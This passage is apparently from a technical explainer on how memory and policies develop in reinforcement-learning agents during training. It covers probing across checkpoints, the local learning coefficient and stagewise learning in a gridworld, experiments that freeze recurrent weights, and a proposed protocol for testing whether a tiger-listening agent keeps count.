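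A probe refitted at each checkpoint shows whether the information is linearly available there. A probe carried forward unchanged from an earlier checkpoint shows whether the information is still in the same format, which matters if a later layer depends on that format. Applying the final checkpoint's probe to earlier checkpoints shows when the final format first appeared. All three methods need the usual probe controls, especially an untrained network. For example, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) found that the larger of two chess networks could already represent some concepts before training.

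*Copying Before Suppression* tracked the same sets of components across training checkpoints. In one model, a set that at first made the answers worse later became useful. A unit's role in the finished network is therefore weak evidence about what it did earlier.

### Measuring the complexity of a solution

The four curves require a hypothesis about what the agent remembers. The local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains it through the volume of weight settings near a solution that are almost as good. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss or regret is higher by less than ε, then for small ε, apart from logarithmic factors,

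$$V(\varepsilon)\propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where λ is the LLC. Halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so a larger λ means that the weights have to be set more precisely.

If a network has two weights and the regret is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disk with area πε, and λ is 1. If the regret is w₁², so the second weight has no effect, they form a strip with width 2√ε, and λ is ½. It is also ½ if the regret is (w₁w₂)², which stays small when either weight is near zero and the other isn't too large. The LLC can therefore be much smaller than half the number of weights.

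Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory behind this measure from supervised learning to agents. They study an idealized learner that gives every weight setting w a probability proportional to

$$\varphi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)},$$

where φ is the prior probability, n is the number of episodes seen and Gₙ is an estimate of the regret from those episodes. Because earlier policies may have produced the episodes, the estimate gives more weight to those that the policy with weights w would have been more likely to produce.

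The total probability near a solution depends on how good it is and how much room there is around it. Settings much more than 1/n worse than the solution have little probability, so the useful volume is about n^(−λ). The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total before normalization. For a solution with regret G, it is approximately

$$F \approx nG+\lambda\log n,$$

and the learner favors the solution with the lowest free energy.

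Now compare a simple solution, with regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁, with a more complex but better one, with lower regret G₂ and higher coefficient λ₂. Their free energies are equal when

$$nG_1+\lambda_1\log n=nG_2+\lambda_2\log n,$$

which gives the critical number of episodes:

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{G_1-G_2}.$$

If the complexity gap is 10 and the regret gap is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n is about 9,100.

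| Episodes | Cost of the simple solution's extra regret, 0.01n | Cost of the complex solution's extra complexity, 10 log n | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 85 | Simple |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Complex |

The switch is fast because probability depends exponentially on free energy. By 9,500 episodes, the complex solution is already about 30 times as probable as the simple one. So a learner can keep a simple, worse policy for a long time and then change quickly, even when no obstacle such as a vanishing gradient slows its learning.

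But n doesn't predict how many episodes a real agent will need. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the regret gap to 0.1 and cut the critical number to about 650 without changing the best policy. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how their idealized learner relates to gradient descent, and treat the theory as a source of predictions to test.

Their main theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more reward than the best policy earns on average from the same starting state. The listening task violates this, because an agent that immediately opens a door and happens to choose the safe one earns more than an optimal agent, which loses reward each time it listens. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this task, though the formula may still be a useful guide.

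### Opposing staircases in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on an agent, the "mouse", that looks for cheese in an open area of 11 × 11 squares. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, which counts for less the longer the mouse takes. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent learned with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. There are only 14,520 possible starting states, so the researchers could calculate the agent's regret exactly.

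The agent typically went through three phases. It first moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed roughly constant within a phase and fell quickly between phases.

To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, the researchers repeatedly nudged the weights with gradient steps and random noise, while keeping them close to their starting values. The estimate is the average increase in regret multiplied by a constant, here 1,000. Across 25 seeds, the mean estimates were 28.4 in the first phase, 126.2 in the second and 328.7 in the third. Regret fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

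They checked two simpler explanations. The overall size of the weights rose steadily, without steps. The LLC was not just a rescaled copy of the regret, because their relationship differed between transitions. But they chose the settings to maximize the number of runs with two transitions, so the results don't measure how common three-phase learning is. With other settings, agents sometimes skipped the middle phase.

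The estimates are also rougher than you would expect from the definition. An estimate of 328.7 means that the nudged weights had 0.33 more regret on average, when an agent can earn at most 1 per episode. That is a large disturbance for a measure of what happens very close to a solution, so the estimates are more useful for comparing checkpoints than as exact exponents. They also take a lot of compute, since each one used five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step.

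Agents that discounted future rewards less took longer to leave the first phase. This fits the formula, because a detour then reduces the return less and the regret gap is smaller. But a smaller gap also weakens the gradient, so ordinary gradient descent could produce the same delay.

In every run, the LLC gradually fell during the final phase while the policy hardly changed. The network was apparently moving to a simpler way of producing the same behavior. This is a good reason to keep saving checkpoints after the reward levels off.

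The agent had no recurrence and saw the whole grid at every step, so it had nothing to remember. The study therefore shows that policies can develop in stages, but it does not show whether memory does too. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating the LLC for one layer at a time. In a recurrent agent, one could estimate it for the recurrent weights and see whether it jumps when the agent starts to count, but this experiment is still a proposal.

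### Testing causes during training

Curves that rise together don't show which change caused which. For that, researchers have to change the training itself.

Freezing the recurrent weights tests whether they need training for the agent to remember. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) kept a recurrent layer at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. In one agent, this left 331,778 of 1,119,746 weights to train. The agents could recall information over hundreds of steps and usually did about as well as fully trained ones.

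Good performance on a memory task is therefore weak evidence that the recurrent weights have learned anything, as it was for the random networks that Hennig and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks, so whether an agent can succeed with frozen recurrent weights probably depends on what it has to remember.

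We could learn more about timing by freezing weights partway through training. Guilhot and colleagues trained supervised networks on subtasks, then froze everything except the input weights and continued training on the full task. A proposed version for reward-trained agents would freeze the recurrent weights at several points along a plateau in reward. If the reward still jumps after an early freeze, the recurrent memory was already good enough and the rest of the network was limiting performance.

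Another test is to change how much the task depends on memory. Ger and Barak varied the length of episodes between runs, and Freeman and colleagues varied how often the agent could see. A proposed variant makes the change in the middle of a run, with two copies of the listening agent starting from the same checkpoint. One copy would continue as before, while the other would see the tiger's location for 1,000 updates and then lose this hint. If the agent was already counting at the checkpoint, and the second copy's count fades while it has the hint, then the agent keeps its memory only while the task requires it.

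Researchers have also blocked or supplied parts of a mechanism during training, though mostly in transformers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fixed parts of a circuit in their final form from the start of training. Forcing one early component to attend to the previous item made little difference, but forcing every component in that layer to do so slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of them had been helping in other ways. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) identified important directions of weight change in one run, then restarted from the same weights and removed those directions from every gradient. The restarted runs stopped at step 10,000, so they don't show whether an ability was prevented or only delayed.

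The closest test for a memory would be to remove it at a checkpoint and resume training. In the listening agent, an experimenter could edit the recurrent weights so that they no longer write to the direction that stores the lead, then count the updates until the agent recovers. If the original plateau lasted 3,000 updates and recovery takes 300, most of what the agent learned during the plateau must have survived elsewhere in the network. Making an equally large edit in a random direction to a second copy of the agent would show how much of the delay comes from the damage alone. This is also a proposed design.

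One could combine parts of two checkpoints, such as the recurrent layer from an early one and the output layer from a late one, to test whether the memory or its use had changed. But *Represented but misread*, which transferred activations between language-model checkpoints, found that such hybrids can fall outside the range of the two originals. A bad result might therefore mean only that the parts use different formats.

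### A protocol for the listening agent

The following experiment is a proposal for combining these methods. In the basic task, played without a fixed end and with rewards discounted by 0.75 per step, several simple rules have the following average returns:

| Rule | What the agent must remember | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door after every sound | Nothing | −13.4 |
| Always listen | Nothing | −4.0 |
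| Open when the last two sounds agree | The previous sound | 1.1 |
| Take the sounds in pairs and open when a pair agrees | The previous sound and whether it began a pair | 1.9 |
| Open at a lead of two | The lead | 1.9 |

An agent opens doors at exactly the same moments under either of the last two rules, because a pair that disagrees always leaves the lead at zero. Optimal play in the basic task therefore doesn't show that an agent keeps count.

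The training task has to make the difference affect performance. After each reset, the doors stay locked for a random number of sounds between zero and eight, and the agent can see whether they are locked. If the lock lasts for four sounds, the pair rule opens a door when both sides are equally likely about 3% of the time, after left-left-right-right or the reverse. In another 19% of cases, it keeps listening even though one side leads by two. An agent with low enough regret has to do better than the pair rule.

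The proposed experiment uses PPO to train 20 GRU agents, each with 32 units and a different seed. Each agent receives its last action as an input. The experimenter saves the agent after every update and records the number of environment steps, since an agent that listens longer completes fewer rounds per update.

The **fixed-history test** replays all 510 histories of one to eight sounds through every checkpoint, with the doors locked until the last sound. It fits the probe for the lead on half of the histories and tests it on the other half. It records the four curves and their onsets, along with the probe's score on the agent's own histories. At the final checkpoint, it also checks whether the decoded lead returns to zero when the last action was to open a door.

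One control is to repeat the measurements on untrained networks and on agents with frozen recurrent weights. Another is to train a group of agents in an environment without locked doors, where the pair rule is enough. The usual checks use random directions and histories that have the same lead in a different order.

Researchers can use a new goal to test whether the agents have a usable world model as well as a state estimate. They give the agents an input that states the goal. During training, the agents also practice saying whether the tiger is behind a named door, left or right, and finishing with the tiger behind the right-hand door. The researchers then ask them, with no further training, to finish with the tiger behind the left-hand door, allowing one opening and enough time to listen.

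An agent that never opens a door succeeds 50% of the time. One that opens a door if the right side takes a lead of two succeeds about 73% of the time, and one that still pursues the old goal succeeds about 27% of the time.

| Result in the finished agents | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| They choose alike after right-left-right-right and left-left-right-right | They don't use a count |
| The lead is no easier to decode than in agents with frozen recurrent weights | Learning the recurrent weights didn't make the count easier to read |
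| Changing the decoded lead affects choices no more than a random change | There is no evidence that they use the direction the probe found |
| They pass the tests of the count and master the right-door goal, but stay at or below 50% on the left-door goal | They estimate the state but show no usable world model |

The last result would be the most direct evidence against a world model. The evidence would be stronger if the agents could still answer questions about the left door, because a misread goal would then be a less likely explanation.
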